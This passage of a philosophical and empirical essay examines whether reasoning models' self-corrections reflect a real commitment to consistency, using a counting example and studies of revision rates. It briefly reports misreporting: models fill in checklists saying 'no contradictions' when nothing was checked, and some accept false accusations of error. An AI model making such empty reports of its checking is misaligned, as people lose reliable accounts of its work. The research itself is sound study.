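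The fifth test is whether the model treats the 70 as its own claim. If the 70 appears in a pupil's homework that a user pastes in, the model can mark it wrong without revising any claim of its own, but if the model wrote the 70 itself, it has to withdraw the claim and reconsider its conclusions. Both versions reach the network as tokens in the same text, so we have to check whether it handles them differently. If a user later asks how many of the numbers are divisible by 2 or 5, a model that has corrected its own figure should answer 60 and be able to say that it earlier gave 70. Writing "I made a mistake" isn't enough, because the phrase is common in human writing and a model could easily reproduce it.

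For the last test, suppose the model corrects 70 to 60 but doesn't update the 30 that depended on it, and a user points this out. A committed thinker would accept the criticism, change the 30 to 40, and check for anything else that depended on the 30. But a model that simply agrees with users might do the same, so the test also needs a false accusation, in which the user insists that a correct 40 should be 30. Rovane expects a committed agent to be open to criticism but also free to dispute it. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, writes that a language model told repeatedly that it is wrong will often waver indefinitely between firm endorsements of inconsistent views. He is writing about models such as GPT-3 and allows that later ones may differ. If a model accepts true and false complaints alike, its apologies are poor evidence that it recognises a failure.

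### What each account needs

List and Pettit would need a system to pass the first four tests. They care most about getting the right results across varied cases, because they require a system to meet the standards robustly. They don't require frequent revision, since a system that seldom contradicted itself would have little to revise. Their basic conditions for agency don't require a system to own its mistakes or regret them.

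Pettit's notion of reasoning requires a stricter version of the first test, in which the system revises a step because it has judged that two of its steps conflict. It also requires the fifth test, because Pettit has in mind a system that regulates its own attitudes, so correcting a pupil's homework wouldn't count.

Rovane's account depends most on the fifth and sixth tests. For the first three, it requires serious attempts but not success, and for the fourth, it requires those attempts to continue when the cases change. Her example of the political rallies also extends the second test, because it implies that a committed thinker must be able to give up its method of checking as well as the steps it checks.

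### How lapses can count against commitment

If a thinker can fail and still be committed, someone determined to defend the model can excuse any single bad trace as a lapse. The claim of commitment would then be compatible with any behavior, but a pattern of successes and failures can still make it more or less probable.

Some invented figures show how. Suppose a committed but careless thinker rechecks after 80% of contradictions and after 20% of sound steps, while a model with an empty habit rechecks after 40% of either. A single recheck after a contradiction is then only twice as probable on commitment as on habit. Now take ten traces that contain a contradiction and ten that don't. If the model rechecks in eight of the traces with a contradiction and two of those without, the evidence favours commitment by

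(0.8/0.4)⁸ × (0.2/0.6)² × (0.2/0.4)² × (0.8/0.6)⁸ ≈ 71 to 1,

even though the model missed two contradictions completely. If it rechecks in four of the ten traces of each kind, the evidence favours habit by about 130 to 1, even though it caught four contradictions. The calculation treats the traces as independent, and real experiments won't come with the percentages attached, but it shows why a few lapses do less damage than a rate of checking that takes no account of whether anything is wrong.

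These odds only compare commitment with an empty habit. A local mechanism for detecting errors would also recheck more often after a contradiction and score just as well. Such a mechanism would probably do worse when several pages separate the 30 from the 70, or when each step looks fine and only the combination is inconsistent, as with the hiring panel. Unfortunately, people do worse in these cases too.

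Pointing out the distant conflict to the model helps test its commitment. Suppose it agrees that the 30 came from the 70, and it can do the new subtraction when asked. If it still repeatedly puts 30 in its final answer, neither ignorance nor difficulty excuses it. This would be strong evidence against commitment on Rovane's account, because she requires a committed thinker to make an effort. A single such answer could be an ordinary lapse, like the journal editors' failure to change their votes.

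### The thermostat objection

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room cools to 19. It detects and corrects a departure from a standard, but nobody thinks it cares about the temperature. A model that detects and removes contradictions might likewise do so without caring about consistency.

Philosophers have had much the same argument about committees. Szigeti defines reasoning as an activity an agent undertakes to maintain or improve the rationality of its own states. He allows that thermostats and pigeons might conform to rational norms without reasoning. Pettit and Deborah Tollefsen, who both defend group agency, want to show that some groups differ from thermostats and pigeons because they recognise that the norms apply to them and act to meet them.

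Szigeti grants that a group can have rational or irrational judgments of its own, including judgments that none of its members hold. But he thinks only the members reason. Reasons guide actions, he argues, and whatever a group does, individuals do. So any reason that guides a group must also be a reason for some individual. When a committee's record turns out to be inconsistent, members committed to the committee acquire a reason to reconsider their votes, and if the record becomes consistent again, they are the ones who made it so. He also thinks that if a tenure committee finds a harmful inconsistency and every member refuses to change their vote, we blame the members, though not necessarily equally.

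He also asks who chose the committee's procedure. If a university administrator who understood the impossibility theorems had imposed a rule that kept the committee consistent, the administrator would have ensured the group's rationality. But if the group itself chose the rule, and can be rational only by following such a rule, then it must already have been following one when it chose, and so on without end.

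Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, makes a related criticism of List and Pettit. Their robot's agency consists entirely of the program that turns its representations and goals into movements. She thinks a real agent has to choose its procedure in light of what it is trying to be; otherwise it is only a "mechanical responder to its program". A charity and a cartel, for example, have different purposes and legal forms, and each should ask whether its way of making decisions suits that kind of organisation. List and Pettit later add critical reflection to their account, but Pauer-Studer objects that they never explain how it connects with the robot's kind of agency.

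Szigeti's argument doesn't transfer directly to language models. He can attribute a committee's reasoning to its members, but none of a network's weights or activations is a plausible reasoner with an interest in keeping the whole consistent. The reasoner would have to be the whole system or the people who trained it. A developer who programs a checking rule is comparable to the administrator. The comparison fits DeepSeek-R1-Zero less well, because DeepSeek didn't prescribe a method of checking.

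Pauer-Studer's condition is harder for a model to meet, since no model chose its own training. But children don't choose their first ways of reasoning either, and Szigeti's regress suggests that nobody could choose all of their procedures using procedures they had already chosen. It seems fairer to ask whether a system can revise a procedure it already uses.

An ordinary thermostat can't check its own reading, so one placed beside a hot oven will leave the rest of the house cold. The model that rechecks its sum by repeating 50 + 20 = 70 has a similar limit, because repeating the addition can't reveal the double counting. If it recognised this and counted by last digit instead, it would have revised its way of checking. But an engineer could build a thermostat with a second sensor and a rule for when to distrust the first, so there may be no sharp line between restoring a set state and caring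 about consistency. A system that could give up either side of a conflict, change how it checks, and reject false accusations would be very different from an ordinary thermostat, though Pauer-Studer could still say that it was only a better device.

### Coherence as a by-product

The thermostat objection rests on the assumption that good reasoners care about consistency. The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that they should. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), he argues that there are no reasons to comply with rational requirements in general, and that the pressure people feel to be rational comes from their beliefs about what they have reason to think or do. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), he uses the name "Myth of Formal Coherence" for the idea that our beliefs and intentions must be formally coherent as such. On his view, someone who responds properly to their reasons will be coherent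 as a by-product.

Hedden (2019), in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, sets out the central argument. Suppose that one ought to believe a claim if and only if one's evidence supports it strongly enough, and that evidence can't support both a claim and its negation to that degree. Anyone who believes both then holds at least one belief that their evidence doesn't support. They have already gone wrong about the evidence, so a separate rule against contradictions isn't needed to say what they ought to believe. In the example, the model should give up 70 because ten numbers belong to both groups, even if nothing else in the trace contradicts 70.

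Lara Buchak and Philip Pettit used group agency to attack this view in 2015. They held that a group gets its evidence through its members' opinions, so a majority in favour of p gives the group conclusive reason to believe p. The hiring panel then has conclusive reason for each of its four judgments, so it responds perfectly to its reasons yet contradicts itself. If responding to reasons doesn't guarantee coherence in a group, they argued, perhaps it doesn't in an individual either.

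Hedden replies that a majority opinion isn't the group's evidence, because only truths can be evidence and majorities can be wrong. At most three of the panel's four judgments can be true, so its real evidence can't support all four. He doesn't say exactly what a group's evidence consists of. It might include anything that at least one member has as evidence, for instance, or only what most members have.

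The reply also depends on the assumption that a body of evidence supports only one attitude toward any claim. Suppose instead that there were two permissible ways of weighing the evidence, and that one supported a claim while the other supported its negation. A person could then believe both, each by a permissible standard. A rule against switching between standards would prevent this, but that rule would itself be a requirement of coherence. Hedden acknowledges that many philosophers reject the assumption, and he doesn't defend it in the paper.

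He also separates the question of what a group ought to believe from the question of which practical mechanisms, such as voting rules, would help it do so. The distinction matters for a reasoning model because its later steps have to rely on the false 70, much as Buchak and Pettit's group relies on its votes. Hedden can say that the 70 was never evidence, but nothing in the trace marks it as false, and a contradiction with another line may be the only sign of the error. So even if he and Kolodny are right about what one ought to believe, a fallible thinker would still benefit from looking for contradictions.

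A false belief can make an inference reasonable, too. A review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality*, a later defence of the view that rationality isn't concerned with coherence as such, describes someone who mistakenly believes that some food contains salmonella. It seems irrational for them to eat it, though there may be no reason not to. Similarly, writing 30 is reasonable for a model that has written 70, even if the 70 is wrong.

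Philosophers also disagree about whether people should think about coherence while they deliberate. According to Daoust (2023), Kolodny considers it irrelevant to good deliberation, while Alex Worsnip thinks it gives deliberation its structure, because we should treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend the broader position that coherence and reasonableness are two deeply different kinds of rationality. Worsnip's proposal fits the first two tests well, because a conflict between attitudes means that something has to be given up, and the evidence determines what.

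When a trace contains two conflicting counts and nothing that favours either, a thinker that wanted only consistency could drop one at random, but one that followed its evidence would suspend judgment on both and count again. Rovane would surely prefer the recount, since avoiding contradictions is only part of her ideal. Kolodny's view therefore threatens her criterion less than it first appears to, but it does mean that a model's attention to contradictions is weaker evidence of commitment than its attention to the reasons for and against each step.

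### Whether habit excludes commitment

People also learn to check their work, which is a problem for the deflationary reading's treatment of learned habit as the alternative to commitment. A teacher might require a class to check every subtraction by adding back, and give marks for it. One pupil writes out the addition and ticks it without comparing the numbers. Another stops when the numbers disagree and looks for the mistake. Both pupils learned their habit from the same lessons, but only the second pupil's habit responds to errors.

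So we can't infer that "Wait" does nothing just because training made it frequent. Millière and Buckner describe a similar mistake, the redescription fallacy, in which people sometimes infer that a language model only predicts tokens because its initial training rewarded it for predicting them. This confuses the objective that shaped the system with a complete description of what the system does. For the same reason, we can't infer a commitment to consistency from the training objective, and have to study the trained model instead.

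Some philosophers think that even a reliable habit of checking isn't enough for reasoning. Markos Valaris argues that reasoning has to reflect the reasoner's own take on the evidence, and that rule-following accounts have trouble explaining this. Paul Boghossian holds that someone makes an inference only if they take their premises to justify their conclusion. The second pupil might fail these conditions if she had learned to stop at a mismatch without knowing why it mattered. She would probably reveal this eventually, perhaps by failing to correct the total at the bottom of the page.

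Rovane may have a further reservation, because she thinks an agent's unity results from effort and will. A pupil who decides to reread every exam answer, and forces herself to do it until it becomes automatic, has a habit that began in a commitment. A model's habit begins when an algorithm adjusts its weights. But the pupil's habit was also somebody else's idea at first, and it can still become part of how she holds herself to a standard. If that is possible for her, an origin in training doesn't by itself rule out commitment. How a model responds to its own lapses would matter more than how it came to check for them.

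### Language models as thinkers and as inner speech

Some philosophers would object much earlier, because they deny that language models think at all. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that thinkers are by nature rational and that ChatGPT doesn't respond correctly to its evidence, so it isn't a thinker. Rovane's allowance for failure gives some reason to doubt this argument, because if being rational only requires holding oneself to a standard, responding badly to evidence doesn't prove that a system isn't rational. Stoljar and Zhang would have to show that ChatGPT's failures are more than lapses.

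Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in *How LLMs Might Think* that the argument fails and also overlooks the possibility that language models have purely associative minds, in which one thought leads to another without any rational connection. They conclude that if these models think at all, they probably think this way. An associative thinker could write even the best continuation in the example, because each line tends to lead to the next. It would do worse where familiar associations pointed to the wrong answer, which is another reason to vary the cases.

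In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further and argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, the lines "70 numbers" and "60 numbers" in a trace don't contradict each other, and readers find a contradiction because they supply the meaning. Even a perfect record of corrections wouldn't refute this, since the dispute is about what it takes for words to mean something.

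Most of the positions that Millière and Buckner survey are less absolute. Demanding accounts require a reasoner to revise its beliefs because it appreciates the reasons for doing so, and Millière and Buckner consider the case that language models do this tenuous. Thinner accounts require only that the system move between structured representations by general procedures, and Millière and Buckner find increasingly suggestive evidence that models can do this. List and Pettit's functionalism is close to the thinner accounts, while Rovane's criterion is closer to the demanding ones.

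The survey also describes Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's proposal that an internal state counts as belief-like only if it is accurate, coherent with others, readable in the same way across different subjects, and used by the model. If coherence is part of what makes something a belief, we can't establish that a model has beliefs without also considering whether they form a unity, so evidence about one question is partly evidence about the other.

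Buckner thinks it is a mistake to look for a complete agent in a language model. He calls these models "agent smoothies" because their training blends text by many people with different views. In their pure form, they also lack lasting memories, consistent goals, and the executive control that keeps a person to a plan. He suggests making them one component of a larger system, where they would play the role that inner speech plays in humans.

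The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky noticed that small children talk to themselves, but they disagreed about why. Piaget saw it as an immature form of conversation that children grow out of. Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems. A child learning to tie shoelaces has to remember the order of the steps and keep her attention on the loops, and a rhyme about rabbit ears helps her do both. Later she mutters the words, and eventually she says them silently. Piaget's view resembles the idea that a reasoning model's "Wait" is just a habit of style, while Vygotsky's resembles the idea that it helps the model reason.

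The comparison is imperfect because the rhyme guides the child's hands and eyes, whereas a model's trace goes back into the network that produced it. On Buckner's proposal, any commitment would presumably belong to the larger system that the speech helps to coordinate. That system might include a memory that kept the corrected answer of 60 after the conversation ended and retrieved it when someone asked the question again a week later.

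Even if the trace is inner speech, it has to affect what comes next. A child who loses her place in the rhyme may tie the wrong loop, and a person writing out a proof relies on each line to write the next. Millière and Buckner warn that reasoning models may not work this way, since they can reach a right answer after invalid steps. An experimenter can test this by deleting the "Wait" and the check that follows it, letting the model continue, and seeing whether it still gets to 40.

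## Counts of what revisions change in ordinary traces

The simplest way to study revision is to collect thousands of unaltered traces and count what changed each time a model went back over its work. These counts can show how often revising fixed anything, though not why the model revised. Most published figures seem to count against the idea that revision keeps a model's reasoning consistent, but some overstate the evidence against it because they leave out how often there was anything to fix.

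### Revisions after the first answer

Kang and colleagues ran eight open-weight reasoning models, with between 7 and 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems: the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025, an easier American competition called the AMC, Olympiad Bench, and MATH500, which is easy for current models. Each model produced 3,427 traces. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, found the proposed answers in the traces, and a separate program marked them right or wrong, so gpt-oss-120b didn't have to solve the problems. People checked 426 of the extracted answers and accepted 94% of them.

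Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of the moves from one proposed answer to the next were confirmatory, and moves from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first answer took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. They also tried stopping Qwen3-8B at the first answer a small detector found. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that this model gained from later revisions in the counts, although the two figures don't match on individual exams.

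Six of the eight models also revised more on easier problems, where they needed it less. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. Magistral Small stated an answer about nine times per trace on MATH500 and four times on the harder AIME, and Qwen3-8B did so about seven and four times. This looks like a habit unconnected to error, though easy answers also take little work to recheck, and on a hard problem the model may have done most of its checking before it has any answer to state.

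*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) studies how models follow paths in images. Its counts for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash come from summaries, so they are a poor guide to how often those models revised.

### The share of wrong answers put right

A model that checks its work carefully will still mostly confirm its answers if most of its first answers are right. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 70 right the first time, and states an answer five times in each trace. That makes 400 moves from one answer to the next. If the model corrected all 30 wrong answers in its second answer and never changed a right one, 30 of those moves would be corrective and the other 370, or 92.5%, would be confirmatory.

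The share of wrong first answers that the model corrects is more informative than the gain in accuracy. With 70% of first answers right and 30% wrong, a gain of 1.4 points means that the model corrects about 5% of its errors (1.4/30), and a gain of 3.5 points means that it corrects about 12%. These are net figures, since a model can also change right answers to wrong ones. If it did this to 1% of its right answers, it would lose 0.7 points and would have to correct about 7% and 14% of its errors, respectively, to end up with the same gains.

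The real models' first answers were not all 70% accurate. Kang and colleagues list the accuracy of each model's first and final answers, so we can calculate the net share repaired. The table covers four of the eight models.

| Model | First answers right, average | Final answers right, average | Net share of errors repaired, average | AIME 2025 only | MATH500 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 9% | 67% |
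| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 3% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 10% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 2% | 29% |

Across all eight models, the average ranges from 7% to 19%. On the two AIME exams, no model corrected more than about 10% of its errors, and one model's final answers on the 2024 exam were slightly worse than its first ones. On MATH500, every model corrected at least 29% of its errors.

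The MATH500 figures may be inflated, though. About 6% of the extracted answers were extraction errors, and the models got only 5% to 16% of their first answers wrong on this set. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate result for a first answer, the trace appears to start wrong and then recover. The same error could inflate the AIME figures, but those are already low.

*REIN* (2026) studies a model trained to reflect on a draft answer and to abstain when the draft is unreliable. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The repair rate is modest, but the model was about twelve times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to spoil a right one, so its changes weren't arbitrary.

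*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from comparing the first full solution in a trace with the later ones. It used problems from AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Among cases where at least one of the two solutions was wrong, the later solution changed a wrong answer to a right one in 1% to 7% and a right answer to a wrong one in 13% to 21%. Among cases where the first solution was wrong, the later one corrected it in 1% to 8%, similar to the AIME figures above.

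The rate at which later solutions spoil correct answers is harder to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' study. In their traces, Qwen3-8B got about 32% of its first answers on AIME 2025 wrong. If we apply Jiang and colleagues' percentages to that error rate, later solutions should lower the model's accuracy by about 6 points through spoiled answers and raise it by 2 through corrected ones. Yet Kang and colleagues found its final answers nearly 3 points more accurate than its first. The two studies probably count different things. A model can try a second method, get it wrong, and still return to its original answer. In that case, the spoiled solutions reflect the quality of the alternatives a model explores more than the quality of its conclusions.

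### Training on traces with more revision

If later revisions repair so little, it is odd that training on traces full of them improves a model. Kang and colleagues investigated this by fine-tuning existing chat models on reasoning traces. They selected traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the right answer more than six times. They cut each trace at the first statement of the answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model finish from each cut. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Traces with more revision were longer, so the last set covered only about half as many problems as the first.

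Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set of traces. Training on Qwen3-8B's traces cut at the sixth answer instead of the first improved accuracy by 4.05 points on average, with 3.75 points from better first answers and only 0.3 from later revisions. With R1's traces, 2.65 points came from better first answers and 1.15 from later revisions. The researchers suggest that the extra revisions expose a model to more ways of solving the same problem.

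Varying the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from none to all, while keeping the problems the same, made no consistent difference to how well the trained models corrected themselves. After a wrong answer, a model's next stated answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time, including for models trained on thousands of corrections.

Kang and colleagues found a similar result when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 4.6 points in one model and 7.7 in the other, while the contribution from later revisions grew by 0.3 and 0.1 points.

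The better first answers that models give after training on revision may come from better checking as well as better problem-solving, because a model can correct itself before it first answers. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote about 12,000 tokens before its first answer and fewer than 4,000 after it, which leaves plenty of room for such early corrections.

### Corrections before the first answer

In the running example, a model might change 70 to 60 before subtracting from 100. Its first answer is then 40, which is right. A count that starts at the first answer records a successful first try with no correction, even though the model made the kind of correction the study is meant to detect.

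In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split 1,260 traces into short steps and labeled how each step related to earlier ones, for example by deriving from them, checking them or contradicting them. The traces came from three reasoning models and two ordinary ones working on AIME problems, science questions and debating topics. Checks on intermediate steps were much more common than checks on a final answer (19.1 per trace compared with 6.1).

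These local checks also seem to work better. Most of the steps that models explicitly corrected (64%) were already valid, but 84% of their replacements were, so the share of faulty steps fell by more than half, from 36% to 16%. This drop isn't comparable with the share of wrong first answers repaired, because it covers only the steps a model chose to correct and leaves out errors it didn't notice. Language models also did most of the labeling, and their labels for the relations between steps agreed only moderately with human labels.

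Lee and colleagues also traced how the faulty steps affected the final answer. In the reasoning models, about 80% of these steps had no connection to the final answer, 14% fed into a wrong answer, and 6% fed into a right one. Often the model had tried an approach, backtracked, and built nothing further on it. So a model can avoid the consequences of an error without identifying it, as when it switches to counting by last digit and never withdraws the 70. It can reach a right answer this way, but this is a poor way to resolve a conflict between one's beliefs.

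Some changes of answer don't appear in the text. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that when researchers made a model answer at successive points in its trace, the answer flipped and soon flipped back about three times per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. A count of written answers would miss any of these flips that the model didn't state.

### Whether checks follow errors

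If a conflict triggers revision, models should check more often when something is wrong. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in traces from four reasoning models. The models often commented on their own reasoning in a third or more of the steps, with the highest share on MATH500. For Qwen3-8B, about half of these steps rechecked an existing result, and most of the others rethought the approach. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks found nothing wrong.

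Long and colleagues included rechecks made in the middle of a trace, so the preference for confirming isn't limited to rechecks after the first answer. They call the checking overused, and they could suppress many of the rechecks, saving up to 20% of the tokens, without losing accuracy. But the 85% to 95% confirmation rate, like Kang and colleagues' 90%, doesn't show what triggers a check. If one intermediate result in twenty is wrong, a model that rechecked every result perfectly would confirm 95% of them. Identifying the trigger would require separate figures for how often the model rechecks sound steps and faulty ones.

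In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected traces in which a model took a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right answer. Ordinary language models did this in under 1% of their outputs, while each of four reasoning models supplied several hundred examples. In 65% to 78% of these examples, an explicit error such as a contradiction or a failed check had already appeared in the text. In the rest, the model questioned an earlier step although no error was visible.

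Most of the successful corrections came after a visible conflict, which we would expect from a commitment to consistency but also from a local error detector. Doubt without a visible conflict was a much less reliable sign of error. On average, only 24% of the corrections that started from doubt alone occurred in traces that were on a wrong path.

Whether 24% is better than chance depends on how often the traces were wrong overall. The share of doubts that fell on a wrong path was 20.5% for Qwen3-8B and 37.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces. In Kang and colleagues' study, these two models got 19% and 38.5% of their first answers wrong. The comparison is rough, because the problem sets differ and a wrong path isn't quite the same as a wrong first answer. But the doubts seem to have fallen on bad traces about as often as they would by chance, which is what we would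 expect if they were an empty habit. Kim and colleagues still think the doubts are useful, because many errors never produce a visible contradiction and unreliable doubts are better than none.

Lee and colleagues found some evidence on the other side when they compared models' remarks about their own steps with whether those steps were correct. Steps the models approved of were correct 78% of the time, compared with 66% for steps they sounded unsure about and 46% for steps they rejected or doubted. The remarks carry some information about errors, even though nearly half of the steps that drew a negative remark were correct. Perhaps a comment on a particular step depends on what is wrong with that step, unlike a general "let me double-check".

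Models sometimes check their reasoning in form only. In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) told two large chat models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, to stop every three steps and fill in a checklist that included consistency with earlier steps. An audit of 100 of Qwen's completed checklists found that 90 were formulaic, along the lines of no contradictions, on track, continue. Only 8 raised a real issue or changed the course of the reasoning. The checklists changed Qwen's answer in 1 of 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and never changed Llama's in 60 runs.

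These weren't reasoning models, and they were instructed to check their steps at fixed intervals whether or not anything was wrong, so we can infer little from the result about what R1 does when it writes "Wait". The result does show that a model can report having checked its steps for contradictions when the report has no effect on anything.

### Changes of strategy and prompted second thoughts

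d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for something rarer, a change of approach in the middle of a trace. They collected over a million traces from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and from Llama 3.1 8B, at intervals during training. The smallest model worked on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which one slides cars around a crowded grid, while the larger two did only mathematics. GPT-4o recorded a shift only if the trace contained a phrase such as "wait" and then a material change in the reasoning.

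Shifts appeared in 6.3% of traces. "Aha!" moments, under the stricter definition given earlier, were rarer. Only 92 of 16,000 pairings of a mathematics problem with a saved copy of the smallest model qualified, even with lenient thresholds and the most random sampling tested. But the definition of a shift is narrow. The instructions for the human annotators who checked GPT-4o's labels excluded minor arithmetic fixes, so a correction from 70 to 60 within the same method might not count.

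Traces with a shift were less accurate. For the smallest model, 2.6% of them were right, against 16.4% of traces without a shift. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Rush Hour produced most of the shifts and almost no right answers, with or without a shift. In mathematics alone, the smallest model got 14% right with a shift and 33% without, and the 7-billion-parameter model got 28% and 66%. Comparing attempts at the same mathematics problem shrank the smallest model's gap from 18 points to 8. On crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate, but the advantage was no longer statistically clear after allowing for differences between clues.

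Even the remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times, and its first approach works in 60 attempts and fails in 40. It changes its approach in 20 of the failing attempts and gets 6 of those right. Only 30% of the attempts with a shift are correct, compared with 75% of the others, yet the shifts have raised the total from 60 to 66. Attempts with shifts will tend to look worse in this comparison if the model shifts mostly when its first approach is failing.

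The models were also small and trained for at most 1,000 steps. The smallest improved by only four points in mathematics, so it may never have learned whatever R1 learned. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did test R1 itself and found shifted traces less accurate there too, but this result deserves little weight. Their grading gave R1 only about 53% on MATH-500, where Kang and colleagues' later version of the model scored 98%. They also give inconsistent figures for how often R1 shifted on these problems, at most 0.25% of traces in the text but about 5% in the tables.

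They then prompted reconsideration themselves by running each model again after it had answered, with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The most uncertain fifth of its traces, where it had spread its probabilities over many possible next tokens, gained 15.4 points, and the others gained 5.8. Uncertain traces contained more errors to begin with, but the net share of errors repaired was still about twice as high, at 19% against 9%. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6 points with the added sentence, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.

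The smallest model's accuracy rose on the second run, which corrected 50,574 wrong answers (about 23% of them) and turned 23,500 right answers into wrong ones (also about 23%). Accuracy rose because the model had been wrong twice as often as it had been right. By comparison, the model in *REIN* spoiled fewer than one right draft in a hundred. Telling the small model to reconsider seems to have made it try again, with little sign that it could tell which answers needed another try.

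In a related test, Kim and colleagues took failed traces from two base models, cut them off at various points, and let the models continue with or without a short expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" Adding the doubt led to correct answers in around 15% of these cases. Without it, the models almost never recovered when the cut came nine-tenths of the way through, so the words themselves made a difference. But because every trace had already failed, the test couldn't measure how often added doubt turns a right answer into a wrong one.

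## Experiments that insert errors or remove checks

Researchers test whether revisions contribute to an answer by changing the text of a reasoning trace and letting the model continue. Some of these experiments suggest that models don't need most of their revisions, while others suggest that a single doubt can change the course of a whole solution. These results conflict less than they seem to, because banning the word "Wait", removing a check and altering a number are different interventions.

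### Banning the word

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, stopped reasoning models from writing 17 words, including "wait", "but", "check" and "again", by making the tokens for those words almost impossible to choose. On AIME 2025, the traces of Alibaba's QwQ-32B became 31% shorter, and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68%. Qwen3-32B's traces became 14% shorter, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.4%. Neither change in accuracy means much, because the exam has only 30 problems. QwQ-32B attempted it five times, so its gain amounts to two answers in 150. Accuracy fell more on questions about images, where Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL lost 7 points on one test set while writing 60% less.

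So the larger models can do mathematics about as well without the word "Wait", and they still check their work. On one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false root under the ban and substituted its solution into both original equations. Without the ban, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times. If this case is typical, the ban mostly removes repetition, which would support the deflationary reading of the word but not of the checking that may follow it.

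Smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Alibaba had trained these by distillation, having them imitate a larger model's output. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on such words in a way that models trained by reinforcement learning don't. But the comparison included only one Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning, and it was also the largest, so size could explain the difference just as well.

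### Replacing a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested whole sentences instead of words. They took ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on R1's traces, solves only some of the time, and collected one right and one wrong trace for each. At every sentence, they had the model write the rest of the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. They then compared the two sets of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the answers are distributed identically and grows as the distributions diverge.

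Sentences that state a plan, express doubt or backtrack had the most influence on this measure. Calculations had less, presumably because the plan had usually settled which calculation would come next. Sentences such as "Let me verify" also had little influence, which fits the finding that most rechecks confirm what the model already has. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same contrast between calculations and sentences that state a plan or express doubt. However, the study covers only 20 traces per model, all from problems near the limit of the model's ability.

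One of these traces shows something closer to what a unified agent would do than any count does. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so it first proposes 20. In sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually gives it 19. It then writes that the two answers disagree, rechecks the arithmetic behind the 19, and explains that the 20 included a leading zero. The conflict prompted the model to recheck its newest result rather than simply accept it. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked later tokens from drawing on the sentence in which the model had decided to recheck the 20. This especially affected the sentences that note and explain the discrepancy, so these steps seem to depend on one another.

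But the model had already reached the right answer when it identified the conflict. Its chances of answering correctly rose so sharply because it switched to another method in sentence 13, before anything in the trace contradicted the 20.

A doubt can also strongly influence later reasoning without leading to a correction. In another trace, the model works out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers from 1 to 488. It gets 89 and writes that this seems quite a large difference. That remark made several later checking sentences 25 to 32 percentage points more likely, but the checks missed the error and the final answer was wrong. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place, where there are 49, so the true difference is 90. It was right to doubt its answer, but for the wrong reason, since the true difference is even larger.

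### Altering a number

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, looked for steps that have almost no effect on the answer. They shift each number in a step by a random amount of up to 3, then stop the model and make it answer at once. If the model's confidence in its original answer barely moves, the step probably contributed little. (If a step contains no numbers, they delete it instead.)

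They make this comparison twice. With the earlier steps intact, it measures how far the step is necessary for the answer. With the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too, it measures how far the step is sufficient to lead the model to the answer when the rest of the trace no longer supports it. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average of the two changes in confidence, ignoring their signs:

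TTS = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

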